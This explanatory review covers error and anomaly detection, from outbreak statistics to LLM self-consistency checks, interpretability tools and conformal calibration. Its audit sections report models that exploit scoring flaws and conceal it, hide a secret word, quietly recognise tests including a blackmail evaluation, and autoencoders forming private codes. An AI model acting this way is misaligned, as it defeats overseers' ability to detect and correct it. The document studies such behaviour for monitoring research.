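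C2 uses the same formula but leaves a two-day gap between the baseline and the current day, which *Applying cusum-based methods for the detection of outbreaks of Ross River virus* calls a guard band. The ratio for a steady rise becomes 6b / 2.16b = 2.78, still just below the threshold. Without random variation, percentage growth of only about 3% a day would trigger C2, but ordinary fluctuations in the counts make such slow growth harder to detect. C3 adds up the amounts by which the C2 ratio exceeds 1 on the last three days and raises an alarm if the sum is above 2. A steady rise gives a sum of 3 × 1.78 = 5.3, so C3 detects it.

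*Comparing Aberration Detection Methods with Simulated Data* tested all three on simulated outbreaks and found that C1 was the least sensitive and C3 the most. On six simulated datasets with no outbreaks, C1 and C2 both raised false alarms 2.8% of the time, and C3 did so 4.8% of the time. The difference in sensitivity between C1 and C2 therefore appeared only in the data with outbreaks. *Review of an Influenza Surveillance System, Beijing, People's Republic of China* describes using the three together on weekly influenza data.

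A fixed baseline keeps a detector from learning to treat a change as normal. The detectors in *The Boiling Frog Threshold* (2026), which concerns gradual drift, compare recent prediction errors with errors recorded before the drift began. But a fixed baseline also produces more and more false alarms if conditions change harmlessly, which is why operators retune. *Is Your Anomaly Detector Ready for Change?* (2023) studied detectors for faults in computer systems and found that retraining on a schedule reduced false alarms about as much as retraining after a drift detector reported a change. It recommends that operators keep comparing retraining methods over time, and acknowledges the cost of the labels this requires. An operator could also keep an old baseline alongside the current one and, when the two differ greatly, have someone check whether the change is harmless before the detector accepts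 it as normal.

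## What can a language model's own outputs not reveal about its errors?

A detector retuned on recent traffic partly compares a gradual change with itself, and a similar problem arises when a language model's answers are judged only against its other answers. An operator usually has no answer key for users' questions but can easily ask the model the same question again. If the answers contradict one another, at least one is wrong, but agreement doesn't show that they are right, because the model may be repeating a mistake.

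The detectors discussed here should flag wrong answers, whether or not the question is unfamiliar. Recall and AUROC therefore measure how well they detect wrong answers, not novel inputs.

### Semantic entropy

When a language model samples an answer, a setting called temperature controls how much the word-pieces vary, and at temperature 0 the model always picks the likeliest one. Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Verify when Uncertain*, describe the usual way to detect errors by self-consistency:

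1. The model answers the question at a low temperature. This is the answer to check.
2. The model answers the same question several more times at a higher temperature.
3. A smaller model, trained to judge whether one statement follows from another, compares every pair of the extra answers.
4. The detector turns these comparisons into a score.

The score called semantic entropy puts answers with the same meaning into one group, so "Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra" count as one answer. If p_c is the share of answers in group c, the score is

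−Σ p_c log p_c

Suppose an operator asks four models for the capital of Australia, ten times each:

| Ten sampled answers | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| 4 Canberra, 3 Sydney, 2 Melbourne, 1 Perth | 1.28 |
| 9 Canberra, 1 Sydney | 0.33 |
| 10 Canberra | 0 |
| 10 Sydney | 0 |

The model that always answers "Sydney" gets the lowest possible uncertainty score, below that of the model that is right nine times out of ten. Any threshold low enough to flag its answer would flag every other answer too. More samples would not help. If a model answers "Sydney" with 99% probability, ten samples will all give that answer about 90% of the time, and ten thousand samples would only estimate the 99% more precisely.

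### Errors that repeat

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) define a self-consistent error as a wrong answer that the model repeats, in meaning, in all k random samples. They took each model's answer at temperature 0 and drew 15 more at temperature 0.5. If even one sample differed in meaning, they counted the error as inconsistent. A higher temperature would have produced more variety, so the number of self-consistent errors depends partly on this setting.

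One study of nine models with between 1 and 72 billion parameters counted inconsistent errors, where a model's answers vary between samples, and self-consistent errors, where it repeats the same wrong answer. On SciQ, a set of science questions, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Disagreement between samples can therefore reveal a smaller share of a larger model's errors. For example, if a small model makes 20 inconsistent and 5 self-consistent errors per 100 questions, a detector that catches every disagreement finds 80% of the errors. If a larger model makes 5 of each, the same detector finds 50%.

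Tan and colleagues then tested several detectors on four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using SciQ and a set of trivia questions. The table gives the average AUROC over the models and question sets. An activation probe is a small classifier that takes a model's features as input.

| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
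| Probability of the answer | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Activation probe, trained on one question set and tested on the other | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| The same, with a second model's features added | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| Activation probe, trained and tested on the same question set | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| The same, with a second model's features added | 0.94 | 0.86 |

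Individual results for semantic entropy on self-consistent errors ranged from 0.36 to 0.54. This follows largely from how such errors are defined. Entropy is zero when all the samples agree and higher for right answers whose samples vary, so the errors can look more reliable than those right answers.

The drop in the other rows is more informative, because those detectors do not compare samples. A model that keeps repeating a mistake usually gives it a high probability, and often rates it as true when prompted. The activation probes did better, but they were trained on answers labelled right or wrong, and the model's outputs alone do not contain those labels. The probes did worse when the test questions came from a different set than the training questions.

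### Adding a second model

Every self-consistency score uses the same table of pairwise comparisons of the sampled answers. If all the answers agree, the table is the same whether they are right or wrong, so no score calculated from it can separate the two cases. To estimate how well the table can predict errors on ordinary questions, Xue and colleagues trained a neural network to predict from it whether the model's answer was wrong. They tested the network on new questions, using three language models and two question sets. In each setting, the best existing score performed nearly as well as the trained network.

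Xue and colleagues treat the network's performance as an approximate upper limit for all self-consistency methods. A better network might extract more information from the table, so this limit is not proven. The estimate also doesn't cover methods that use the content of the answers, which the table leaves out.

The ceiling rose when they added a verifier, a second language model that answers the same questions. The new network also received comparisons between the two models' answers. A simple weighted average did almost as well:

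S = (1 − w) D_self + w D_cross

D_self is the average disagreement among the first model's answers, D_cross is the average disagreement between its answers and the verifier's, and w is a weight between 0 and 1. If the verifier were always right, one minus D_cross would be the probability that the first model was right. But even a verifier weaker than the first model raised the ceiling. A verifier can expose an error without knowing the right answer, as long as it does not make the same mistake.

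Tan and colleagues measured how often two models share mistakes. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. This is encouraging, but it concerns one pair of models, and Llama is five times the size of Qwen and may have answered many of the questions correctly. Two models trained on similar text could share more errors, a problem that also limits ensembles.

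For the results in the table above, Tan and colleagues used the second model differently. They gave it the question and the first model's answer, trained an activation probe on its features, and combined the two models' scores. For answers from Qwen2.5-7B to SciQ questions, this raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.825 to 0.836 when the second model was a smaller one from the same family. A small Llama model raised it to 0.845, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model raised it to 0.879. With a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, the best weighting gave no weight to the first model's features.

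A verifier also causes false alarms when its own answer is wrong. Suppose the first model gives 900 right answers and 100 self-consistent errors, and the verifier shares 10 of those errors. Flagging every disagreement catches the other 90. If the verifier is wrong on 20% of the questions the first model answered correctly, the detector also flags 180 right answers.

Running a second model on every question takes a lot of computation, so Xue and colleagues propose a two-stage procedure. It accepts an answer if the first model's samples agree closely, flags it if they disagree strongly, and runs the verifier only for cases in between. They found that this kept detection performance high with much less computation. However, the first stage accepts nearly all self-consistent errors, so these never reach the verifier. To catch them, an operator would also have to send the verifier some of the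 unanimous answers.

### Models that judge their own text

Many requests, such as one for a poem or a summary, have no single right answer, so developers often ask a language model to grade the responses. A model that grades its own responses may rate them too highly. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) describes this tendency, called self-preference, as particularly concerning because it can undermine the evaluation.

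The bias in models' ratings of their own answers varies in size and even direction. *UDA* (2025) compared judges' ratings of their own answers with the ratings that other judges gave. The difference ranged from −38% to +90% on ArenaHard, a benchmark for chat models, and from −21% to +56% on another dataset. Some models therefore underrate their own work, and a developer cannot apply one correction to all of them. Measuring the bias also requires other judges, which may share biases. A model may also rate its answers above another model's because they are better.

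Models probably favour their own text partly because it is familiar. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) cites earlier findings that models better at recognising their own text also favour it more. It also reports that having a model revise its own work made the text more fluent but strengthened the bias. *UDA* suggests that a judge model's internal probabilities may favour familiar styles, which would fit with the tendency of a model's own samples to have low perplexity under that model. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) tries to reduce the bias by changing the style of the responses and the data used in post-training.

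When a model judges its own responses, an operator cannot tell from a low rate of flagged responses alone whether the responses are good or the standard is too lenient.

### Asking questions about a model's features

A model's features, or activations, may contain evidence of an error that is missing from its answers, as the activation probes suggest. But a probe detects only what its training labels describe, so researchers have trained language models to describe activations in ordinary words.

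Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, fine-tuned copies of several language models to answer questions about the original models' features. Each question contains placeholder symbols. At each placeholder, the program adds a feature vector v from the original model to the oracle's own feature vector h, after scaling v to the same length:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ v / ‖v‖

The oracles trained on about a million examples of three kinds: questions about hidden instructions given to the original model, yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether its sentiment was positive, and tasks that involved predicting up to 20 word-pieces before or after the place where the features came from. Training rewarded the oracle for matching a known answer to each example.

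The main tests used fine-tuned models whose features the oracles had never seen. In one test, 20 versions of Gemma-2-9B gave hints about a secret word but never stated it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that read the model's internals. In another, models had learned invented facts about fictional people. Oracles for the open models answered about 14% of questions about these people correctly, while untrained copies answered about 5% correctly. The oracles found information outside their training data, but most of their answers in these two tests were wrong.

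Karvonen and colleagues report that the oracles often guess wrongly and are not trained to express uncertainty. In a summary of the work, Anthropic adds that an oracle may draw a conclusion that the original model never reached. For example, the original model may have registered several clues about a user without concluding that the user is Irish. An oracle could draw that conclusion itself and present it as the model's belief.

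Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, tested how much the oracles depend on nearby text. They collected 54 neutral phrases that a model had written both when solving a complete problem and when solving one that lacked essential information. The model's features should have differed even though the words were identical. The oracle gave the same verdict in 53 of the 54 cases and never identified the missing information. On arithmetic problems, it repeatedly predicted answers of 10 and 12, even when the true answer was −8,369. It did better when the researchers artificially pushed a model's features towards pirate talk, detecting a slight push before the model's text noticeably changed.

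Some of the poor results came from the default threshold. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) found that oracles often answered "No" whatever the question. On a test for sycophancy (answers slanted to please the user), this gave an accuracy of only 50%. But the oracle's scores still contained useful information, because the gap between its scores for "Yes" and "No" gave an AUROC of 0.83.

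Bauer and colleagues made the oracles less vague with better training questions, but the oracles still often made false statements. They also applied self-consistency to the oracle itself, keeping only answers on which at least eight of ten samples agreed. On the secret-word test, this raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3% but left only 19.4% of the items. About one in 18 of the remaining answers was still wrong, which the researchers could measure only because they knew the secret words.

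### Checking a description by reconstruction

Natural language autoencoders do not need questions with known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two models together. The verbalizer turns a feature vector h into a short text, and the reconstructor turns the text back into a vector ĥ. The verbalizer's reward is

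r = −‖h − ĥ‖²

so it is highest when the reconstruction is exact. Before this stage, both models train on summaries written by Claude, Anthropic's language model, which gives the verbalizer a readable style. A penalty for moving too far from that starting point helps to keep the text readable. The finished autoencoders recovered 60% to 80% of the variance in the features.

The reward does not depend on whether the text is true. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a successful reconstruction shows only that the text contains enough information to identify the features. A library's shelf mark likewise identifies a book without describing its contents.

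Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a substantial rate of false claims, which stayed roughly constant during training. Claims about the general theme of a text were more reliable than specific ones. For example, given a passage about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. On average, removing true claims harmed the reconstruction more than removing false ones, but the difference was too noisy to identify individual false claims. These checks covered only claims about the text, because nobody can directly check a claim about what the model believed.

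In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) tested individual claims in descriptions from a public autoencoder for Qwen-2.5-7B. The descriptions scored 0.84 for reconstruction, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Dingeto replaced 1,517 specific claims with false alternatives, one at a time, and only about 2% of the changes made the reconstruction noticeably worse. The true share of claims that affect reconstruction is probably higher, since a similar test detected a topic known to be present in the features only 28% of the time. Still, a good reconstruction score is weak evidence for any particular detail in a description.

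In small artificial settings, Dingeto also found that the two models developed private codes, in which false wording helped the reconstructor recover the features. An independently trained reconstructor revealed the codes, because only 8% to 23% of the coded claims affected its reconstruction, compared with 53% to 89% for the original reconstructor. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes in their larger autoencoders by paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering them and translating them into French. These changes made reconstruction only slightly worse, so private codes do not seem to explain most of the false claims in those autoencoders.

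Better reconstruction does not always make the descriptions more useful. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, followed autoencoders for Qwen3-8B through 500 rounds of training. Scores on all their tests rose during the first 100 rounds. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became worse at revealing how the model had solved a maths problem or when a book was written. Penalising false claims throughout training made the descriptions vague, but penalising them only in a short final phase made the descriptions more accurate with little added vagueness.

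### Tests in model audits

Autoencoders have nevertheless found things the model's outputs did not show. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave one to an AI agent investigating a model that had learned to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal this. The agent could then identify the cause without seeing the model's training data, which had not been reliably possible with earlier tools. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied autoencoders unchanged to 12 models fine-tuned to conceal a word. The autoencoders' descriptions named the word at 14% to 27% of the positions tested.

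Autoencoders can also miss what researchers use them to find. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an autoencoder to look for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 recognised a test without saying so. The autoencoder's descriptions contained such signs in 2 of 50 ordinary coding transcripts, both about designing tests, and in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. But on an evaluation that tempted the model to commit blackmail, the descriptions mentioned awareness less often than the model stated it openly. The researchers had sampled only 50 tokens from each long response, and even descriptions taken right beside the open statements did not mention a test.

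The tools also did not help with predicting behaviour. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents a transcript and asked whether a particular change to the prompt would alter the model's behaviour. They had found the right answers by making each change and sampling the model again. Agents with an activation oracle or a natural language autoencoder did no better than agents that only read the transcript. The tools' outputs usually described both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never described whether one caused the other. Most of the behaviours were simple, so the tools may be more useful for complicated ones such as deception. Until a test shows this, the researchers recommend treating causal claims based on these tools as suggestive and, where possible, checking them by changing the prompt or the features.

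## What does a calibration set guarantee, and what does it leave open?

Conformal p-values let a developer set a detector's threshold with a guaranteed limit on false alarms, whether its score comes from pixel densities, a classifier's features or a language model's repeated answers. The guarantee is useful because it holds for any score, but since that includes bad scores, it doesn't limit misses.

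### From ranks to p-values

Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, describe the standard procedure. With a calibration set of n examples, each new input x receives a p-value:

p(x) = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as S(x)) / (n + 1)

If 4 of 999 calibration examples score at least as high as an input x, the p-value of x, written p(x), is (4 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.5%. The detector flags x if p(x) ≤ α, to keep the false positive rate at or below α.

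To see why this works, suppose that x is normal and exchangeable with the calibration examples, meaning that all orderings of the n + 1 inputs are equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. If there are no ties, x is equally likely to have the highest score, the second highest, or any other rank. Its p-value is at most α only if its score is among the top α(n + 1), rounded down, which happens with probability at most α. Ties can only raise the p-value. This holds for any distribution, even if the detector gives random scores. But the detector must not have been trained on the calibration examples, because it would probably score them as more familiar than new normal inputs.

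With n calibration examples, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1). For 50 examples this is about 2%, so a detector set to a 1% false positive rate never flags anything, even an input stranger than all 50. A 1% threshold needs at least 99 examples.

### How much one calibration set can mislead

The guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets a developer might have drawn. Bates and colleagues point out that this may not satisfy someone who has only one. If ℓ is α(n + 1) rounded down, the true false positive rate for a given calibration set follows a Beta(ℓ, n + 1 − ℓ) distribution. For a target of 1%, this gives:

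| Calibration examples | Average false positive rate | Standard deviation | Range for 95% of calibration sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 1% | 1.0 points | 0.03% to 3.7% |
| 999 | 1% | 0.3 points | 0.5% to 1.7% |
| 9,999 | 1% | 0.1 points | 0.8% to 1.2% |

Cutting the spread to a third takes about ten times as much data. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, found similar variation in detectors of AI-written text, for which human writing is the normal data. One detector with a target rate of 5% had a true rate of anywhere from 1.9% to 9.8% when they calibrated it on 100 passages, and from 4.3% to 6.0% when they used 1,500.

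With 999 examples and the threshold at the tenth-highest calibration score, about 46% of calibration sets give a true false-alarm rate above 1%. Setting the threshold at the sixth-highest score instead keeps the rate at or below 1% for about 93% of calibration sets, but lowers recall in the earlier worked example (novel scores with mean 2) from 37% to about 30%. Bates and colleagues also derive corrections that hold for all thresholds at once, so a developer can choose the threshold after seeing the scores. With 1,000 examples and 90% confidence, one of these corrections raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038.

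### Many inputs and few novel ones

A false positive rate of 1% can still produce too many alarms. Suppose a system receives a million inputs a day, of which 10 are novel, and the detector has a recall of 37%, as in the worked example. Each day, the detector raises on average about 10,000 false alarms and 3.7 true ones, so reviewers must examine about 2,700 flagged inputs for each novel one they find.

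An operator may therefore prefer to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of flagged inputs that are normal. The usual method is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure:

1. Collect a batch of m inputs and sort their p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Find the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most αk/m.
3. Flag the k inputs with the smallest p-values, or none if no k qualifies.

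If nearly all m inputs in a batch are normal, a cut-off of αk/m flags about αk normal inputs. So if k inputs are flagged in total, a share of about α are false alarms.

The p-values in a batch are not independent, because they all depend on the same calibration set. If its scores happen to be low, every p-value in the batch tends to be low. Bates and colleagues prove that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure still keeps the false discovery rate at or below α, again on average over calibration sets. Other methods fail, including Fisher's method, which combines the p-values of a batch to test whether it contains any anomaly. With a target of 5% and a batch three times the size of a large calibration set, the false alarm rate of Fisher's method is 20.5%.

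The procedure helps little with the million daily inputs. With a target of 10%, flagging ten inputs requires p-values of one in a million or less, and in the worked example only about 0.3% of novel inputs are that extreme. With a calibration set of 999, the smallest possible p-value is one in a thousand. The procedure would then flag nothing unless at least 10,000 inputs had that value, and normal traffic would supply only about 1,000. On a typical day the operator would receive no alarms and miss all ten novel inputs, even though the false discovery rate would be within its limit.

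Hennhöfer and Preisach (2026) calculate in *Beyond Validity* how the size of the calibration set limits even a perfect detector, one that ranks every anomaly above every normal input. With 1,000 calibration examples, a batch of 1,000 and a target false discovery rate of 10%, the procedure finds all the anomalies if the batch contains ten, but 3.1% of them on average if it contains five. Flagging only five inputs requires p-values of at most 0.0005, but the smallest possible p-value is 1/1,001, or about 0.001. The procedure can therefore flag the five anomalies only if enough normal inputs also have very small p-values.

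### Why none of this limits misses

The proof applies only to normal inputs, because a novel input need not be equally likely to take each rank. If novel inputs score as more ordinary than normal ones, as images of house numbers did under Glow, a detector with a 1% threshold flags fewer than 1% of the novel inputs.

Recall can vary widely under the same guarantee. Bates and colleagues applied the same type of detector to seven datasets, with a target false discovery rate of 20% and anomalies making up 10% of each test set. The average false discovery rate was about 20% or lower on all seven, but average recall was 0% on a collection of object images, 18% on mammograms, 68% on credit-card fraud and 98% on sensor readings from the space shuttle.

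A detector with a good AUROC can still miss nearly all anomalies when the false discovery rate must be kept low. Hennhöfer and Preisach simulated two detectors with an AUROC of 0.9, using batches in which 5% of inputs were anomalies. At a false discovery rate of 10%, one had a recall of 49.5% and the other 0.02%. The better one gave some anomalies scores extreme enough to pass a strict threshold, and others fairly ordinary scores. The worse one gave most anomalies moderately high scores, which were too low to pass.

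The same pattern appeared in real data, where recall followed the share of anomalies that scored above 99.5% of normal inputs much more closely than AUROC. A detector with an AUROC of 0.970 found only 4% of anomalies on a dataset of handwritten digits, while another with an AUROC of 0.867 found 34% on satellite data. Doubling the calibration set from 1,000 to 2,000 examples changed recall by a median of 0.2 percentage points, while replacing the detector raised it from 3% to 25% on one dataset. But a small calibration set can limit recall even for a perfect detector, which would average only 2.6% with 100 calibration examples, batches of 100 and five anomalies per batch.

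A developer can make this last calculation without any anomalies, and should do so before spending money on a better detector. The calculation can show that a design is certain to fail, but showing that a design works requires labelled anomalies.

### Anomalies in the calibration set

If a calibration set taken from traffic logs includes unnoticed anomalies with high scores, they raise the threshold. In the worked example, if 5% of the calibration set comes from the novel distribution, the threshold for a nominal 1% false positive rate rises from 2.33 to about 2.95. The true rate falls to 0.16%, and recall falls from 37% to 17%.

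Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, prove that contamination lowers the false positive rate whenever the hidden anomalies tend to score higher than normal inputs. *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for particle physics and describes the method as failing safe, since contamination reduces sensitivity but doesn't produce false discoveries. That description suits a physicist worried about announcing a particle that doesn't exist, but for the operator of a safety monitor, losing recall without noticing is more dangerous than raising false alarms.

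Repairing a calibration set by deleting its most suspicious examples also deletes normal examples with high scores, which makes the threshold too low. *When Does Trimming Help Conformal Prediction?* (2026) shows that trimming leaves the distribution of clean scores undistorted if a clean example's chance of being kept doesn't depend on its score. Trimming by the score itself violates this condition.

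Bashari and colleagues propose a method called Label-Trim. A person checks the calibration examples with the highest scores, 50 in most of their tests, and removes only the real anomalies. The table gives their results with CIFAR-10 as the normal data, anomalies from six other image collections, 5% contamination and a target false positive rate of 1%:

| Calibration set | False positive rate | Recall, relative to the contaminated set |
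|---|---|---|
| Contaminated set, unchanged | 0.4% | 1.00 |
| Highest 5% of scores removed | 3.6% | 4.16 |
| Label-Trim with 50 labels | 0.8% | 1.79 |
| 50 random examples, labelled, anomalies removed | 0% | 0 |
| All anomalies removed | 0.9% | 1.96 |

Deleting the highest 5% gives the best recall only because it allows far more false alarms than the target. With the 50 random examples as the calibration set, the detector flags nothing because no p-value can fall below about 2%. Label-Trim recovers most of the lost recall with very little work. It can't find hidden anomalies with ordinary scores, but these hardly affect the threshold. The detector would miss similar inputs even with a clean calibration set.

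### Traffic that drifts

Exchangeability also fails when normal traffic changes after calibration. If a developer knows how the mix of inputs has changed, weighting the calibration examples can correct for it. Let w(x) be the density of inputs like x in current normal traffic divided by their density in the calibration data. The weighted p-value is

p(x) = [w(x) + total weight of calibration examples scoring at least S(x)] / [w(x) + total weight of all calibration examples]

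Suppose 10% of the messages in a calibration set are in Spanish, but Spanish now accounts for half of normal traffic. Each Spanish message gets a weight of 5 and each of the others about 0.56, so the weighted set is half Spanish, like current traffic.

Weighting needs calibration examples of every kind of normal input that now arrives. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) notes that it handles shifts between overlapping distributions, not arbitrary shifts between disconnected ones. Even with some overlap, weighting can make part of the traffic impossible to flag. Suppose only one of 999 calibration messages is in Portuguese, and Portuguese now makes up 10% of traffic. The Portuguese calibration message and each new Portuguese message then get a weight of about 100, so a new one's p-value can't fall below about 9%. A detector with a 1% threshold will never flag a Portuguese message,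 however strange it is.

Hennhöfer and Preisach measured how much recall is lost by reweighting an old calibration set instead of using a fresh one. In a simulation where the old and new normal distributions shared half their mass, 1,000 weighted old examples gave a recall of 17% or 23%, depending on how the shift was related to the scores. The same number of fresh examples from the new distribution gave about 56%. On real datasets with a mild shift, median recall was 9.9% without weights, 8.1% with the correct weights and 5.2% with weights estimated from data. Ignoring the shift isn't safe either, because under a stronger one the unweighted method had a median false discovery rate of about 25% when the target was 10%. If an operator can verify a fresh set of normal inputs, recalibrating on it is clearly better than reweighting an old one.

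With weighting, the proof that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate no longer holds. Lim (2026), in *Almost Controlled*, proves that the rate can exceed its target, although the procedure had seemed to work in experiments. In one counterexample, with 80 calibration examples, a batch of eight and a target of 10%, the false discovery rate is 11.4%. The heaviest calibration example in that case may weigh 137 times as much as the lightest. If B is this ratio and q is the target, the largest possible excess, as a fraction of the target, is of order √(Bm/(nq)) when that quantity is small, so it shrinks as the calibration set grows. Lim also derives a lower level at which to run the procedure so that the original target is guaranteed. For most users, the loss of recall is probably a larger problem than the excess.

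To detect gradual change, an operator can monitor the whole stream of p-values. If the inputs are exchangeable, the p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and nobody can make money on average by betting on them. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets against an even spread. One possible bet multiplies the stake by 1.5 − p for each p-value p, so the stake grows when p is below 0.5. The monitor raises an alarm when the stake reaches c. Without a real change, the probability that this ever happens is at most 1/c, so setting c = 100 limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 1%.

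WATCH adds weighting to this scheme. When a first monitor detects that the inputs have changed, WATCH starts reweighting the calibration data. A second monitor bets against the weighted p-values and raises an alarm if reweighting doesn't explain the change. Prinster and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 photographs with altered brightness. A standard monitor raised an alarm at a very slight change, while WATCH adapted to slight and moderate changes and raised an alarm only at the most severe.

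This avoids some of the danger of retuning on recent traffic, because WATCH's main monitor scores the model's errors. If the model starts to fail on a new kind of input, its errors can still trigger an alarm after reweighting. But the operator must learn the correct answers soon after the model responds, which is often impossible. The monitor also tests the stream as a whole, so ten novel inputs in a million would be unlikely to trigger an alarm.

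### Groups with different error rates

Even without drift, an average false positive rate can hide large differences between kinds of normal input. Janga and Zhan used a mixture of sources to calibrate a detector of AI-written text, setting it to wrongly flag 5% of human passages of 50 tokens (words or word-pieces). It wrongly flagged 13.2% of passages from Wikipedia and 0.8% of news passages.

The false positive rate also depends on passage length. Many such detectors average a score over the tokens of a passage, and averages over fewer tokens vary more. At a quarter of the original length, the standard deviation of the averages doubles, so a threshold set 2.33 standard deviations above the mean is only 1.16 above it, and the false positive rate rises from 1% to 12.2%. With Binoculars, a detector that compares two language models' predictions, a threshold set for a 5% false positive rate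 on 200-token passages flagged 29% of 10-token human passages. For another detector, based on the probability of the text, the rate fell to 1% because short human passages had lower average scores.

Calibrating each length separately brought the average rate back to 5% for every detector and length tested. Short passages were still harder to judge, with Binoculars catching 59% of machine-written passages of 200 tokens but only 11% of those of 10 tokens.

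Differences between groups of people can be harder to remove. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, ran detectors on non-native academic writing from before ChatGPT, so every flag was a mistake. False positive rates ranged from 0.2% to 100%, depending on the detector. Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, gives a lower limit for any detector:

false positive rate for a group ≥ recall − TV

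TV is the total variation distance between the group's writing and AI-written text, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set of texts. If TV is 0.5 for some group, a detector with 80% recall must wrongly flag at least 30% of that group's writing. Calibrating a separate threshold for the group can reduce its false positive rate to 5%, but recall at that threshold is then at most 55%.

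Calibrating each group separately also requires much more data. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) notes that each group needs enough calibration documents, that the documents within a group must be exchangeable, and that researchers need permission to use the attributes that define the groups. With 20 groups and a 1% threshold, at least 1,980 examples are needed to be able to flag anything in every group, and about 20,000 to keep the spread of each group's rate near 0.3 percentage points. In *Conformal Novelty Detection via Data-enhanced Localization*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) offer an alternative for novelty that lies in the relationship between variables. They use both calibration and test data to estimate what is normal given an input's other attributes, then recalibrate the result to control the false discovery rate.

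Janga and Zhan suggest that a detector should give no verdict where its recall is too low. When they required a recall of 80%, the detector gave no verdict at any length up to 200 tokens. They could apply this rule because they had machine-written passages on which to measure recall, but a developer who wants to detect novel inputs has no sample of those inputs.

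## When does disagreement within an ensemble reveal a novel input?

An ensemble lets a developer compare the answers of several models trained on the same normal data. If the models disagree about an input, the data did not determine the answer, possibly because the input is novel. The comparison requires no novel examples, but it misses any novel input on which the models agree, and a developer can't tell from normal data how common such inputs are.

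### Deep ensembles

*Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) introduced what is now the standard method, which trains several networks, five by default, on all the training data and averages their class probabilities. The networks differ only in their random starting weights and the order in which they see the examples. Giving each network its own random sample of the data, a common way to add variety, made the results worse. Such a sample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and neural networks usually do better with more data.

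The uncertainty of the averaged prediction has two parts:

entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the individual predictions + disagreement

The average part, called aleatoric uncertainty, is high when each model is unsure. The disagreement part, called epistemic uncertainty, is high when the models make different predictions. The following table shows both parts for two models and two classes.

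| Model A | Model B | Total uncertainty | Average part | Disagreement part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50% | 50%, 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 99%, 1% | 1%, 99% | 0.69 | 0.06 | 0.64 |
| 99%, 1% | 99%, 1% | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0 |

The top row could come from a normal photograph of objects from two classes. Its averaged probabilities are the same as in the middle row, so a score based only on the average can't distinguish the two cases. The disagreement part can, which removes one cause of false alarms. The bottom row could come from a clear picture of a truck or from a picture of a dog that both models classify as a truck, and no score calculated from these outputs can distinguish those two.

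Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained ensembles on handwritten digits and tested them on letters. A detector needs the averaged prediction to have high entropy on novel inputs, and its entropy on the letters rose as they added networks. The networks agreed most on the letter I, which looks like a 1.

Ensembles do fairly well on standard benchmarks. *Semi-supervised novelty detection using ensembles with regularized disagreement* (Țifrea, Stavarache and Yang, 2020) reports that ordinary ensembles of five networks had AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.97 on far OOD images and 0.78 to 0.92 on near OOD images, which came from unseen classes of the same dataset.

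### Why the models may agree

Networks that start from different random weights can still learn the same feature. Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, attribute this to simplicity bias, the tendency of ordinary training to find the simplest feature that predicts the labels and ignore others that predict them equally well. They coloured handwritten digits so that colour and shape both identified the digit in the training data, with every 1 pink and every 5 orange. An ordinary network trained on these digits was only 12.3% accurate on digits with random colours, close to the 10% expected from guessing, because it had learned colour and ignored shape. Five such networks would probably all classify a pink 5 as a 1, making the ensemble confident in the wrong answer.

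In another experiment, Pagliardini and colleagues trained pairs of networks to tell 0s from 1s. They then made artificial images by blending a 0 with a 1 and by extending the blend past either digit. The pairs trained in the ordinary way were uncertain only about images near the boundary between the two classes. Far from the boundary, both networks confidently gave the same answer, although no real digit looks like those images.

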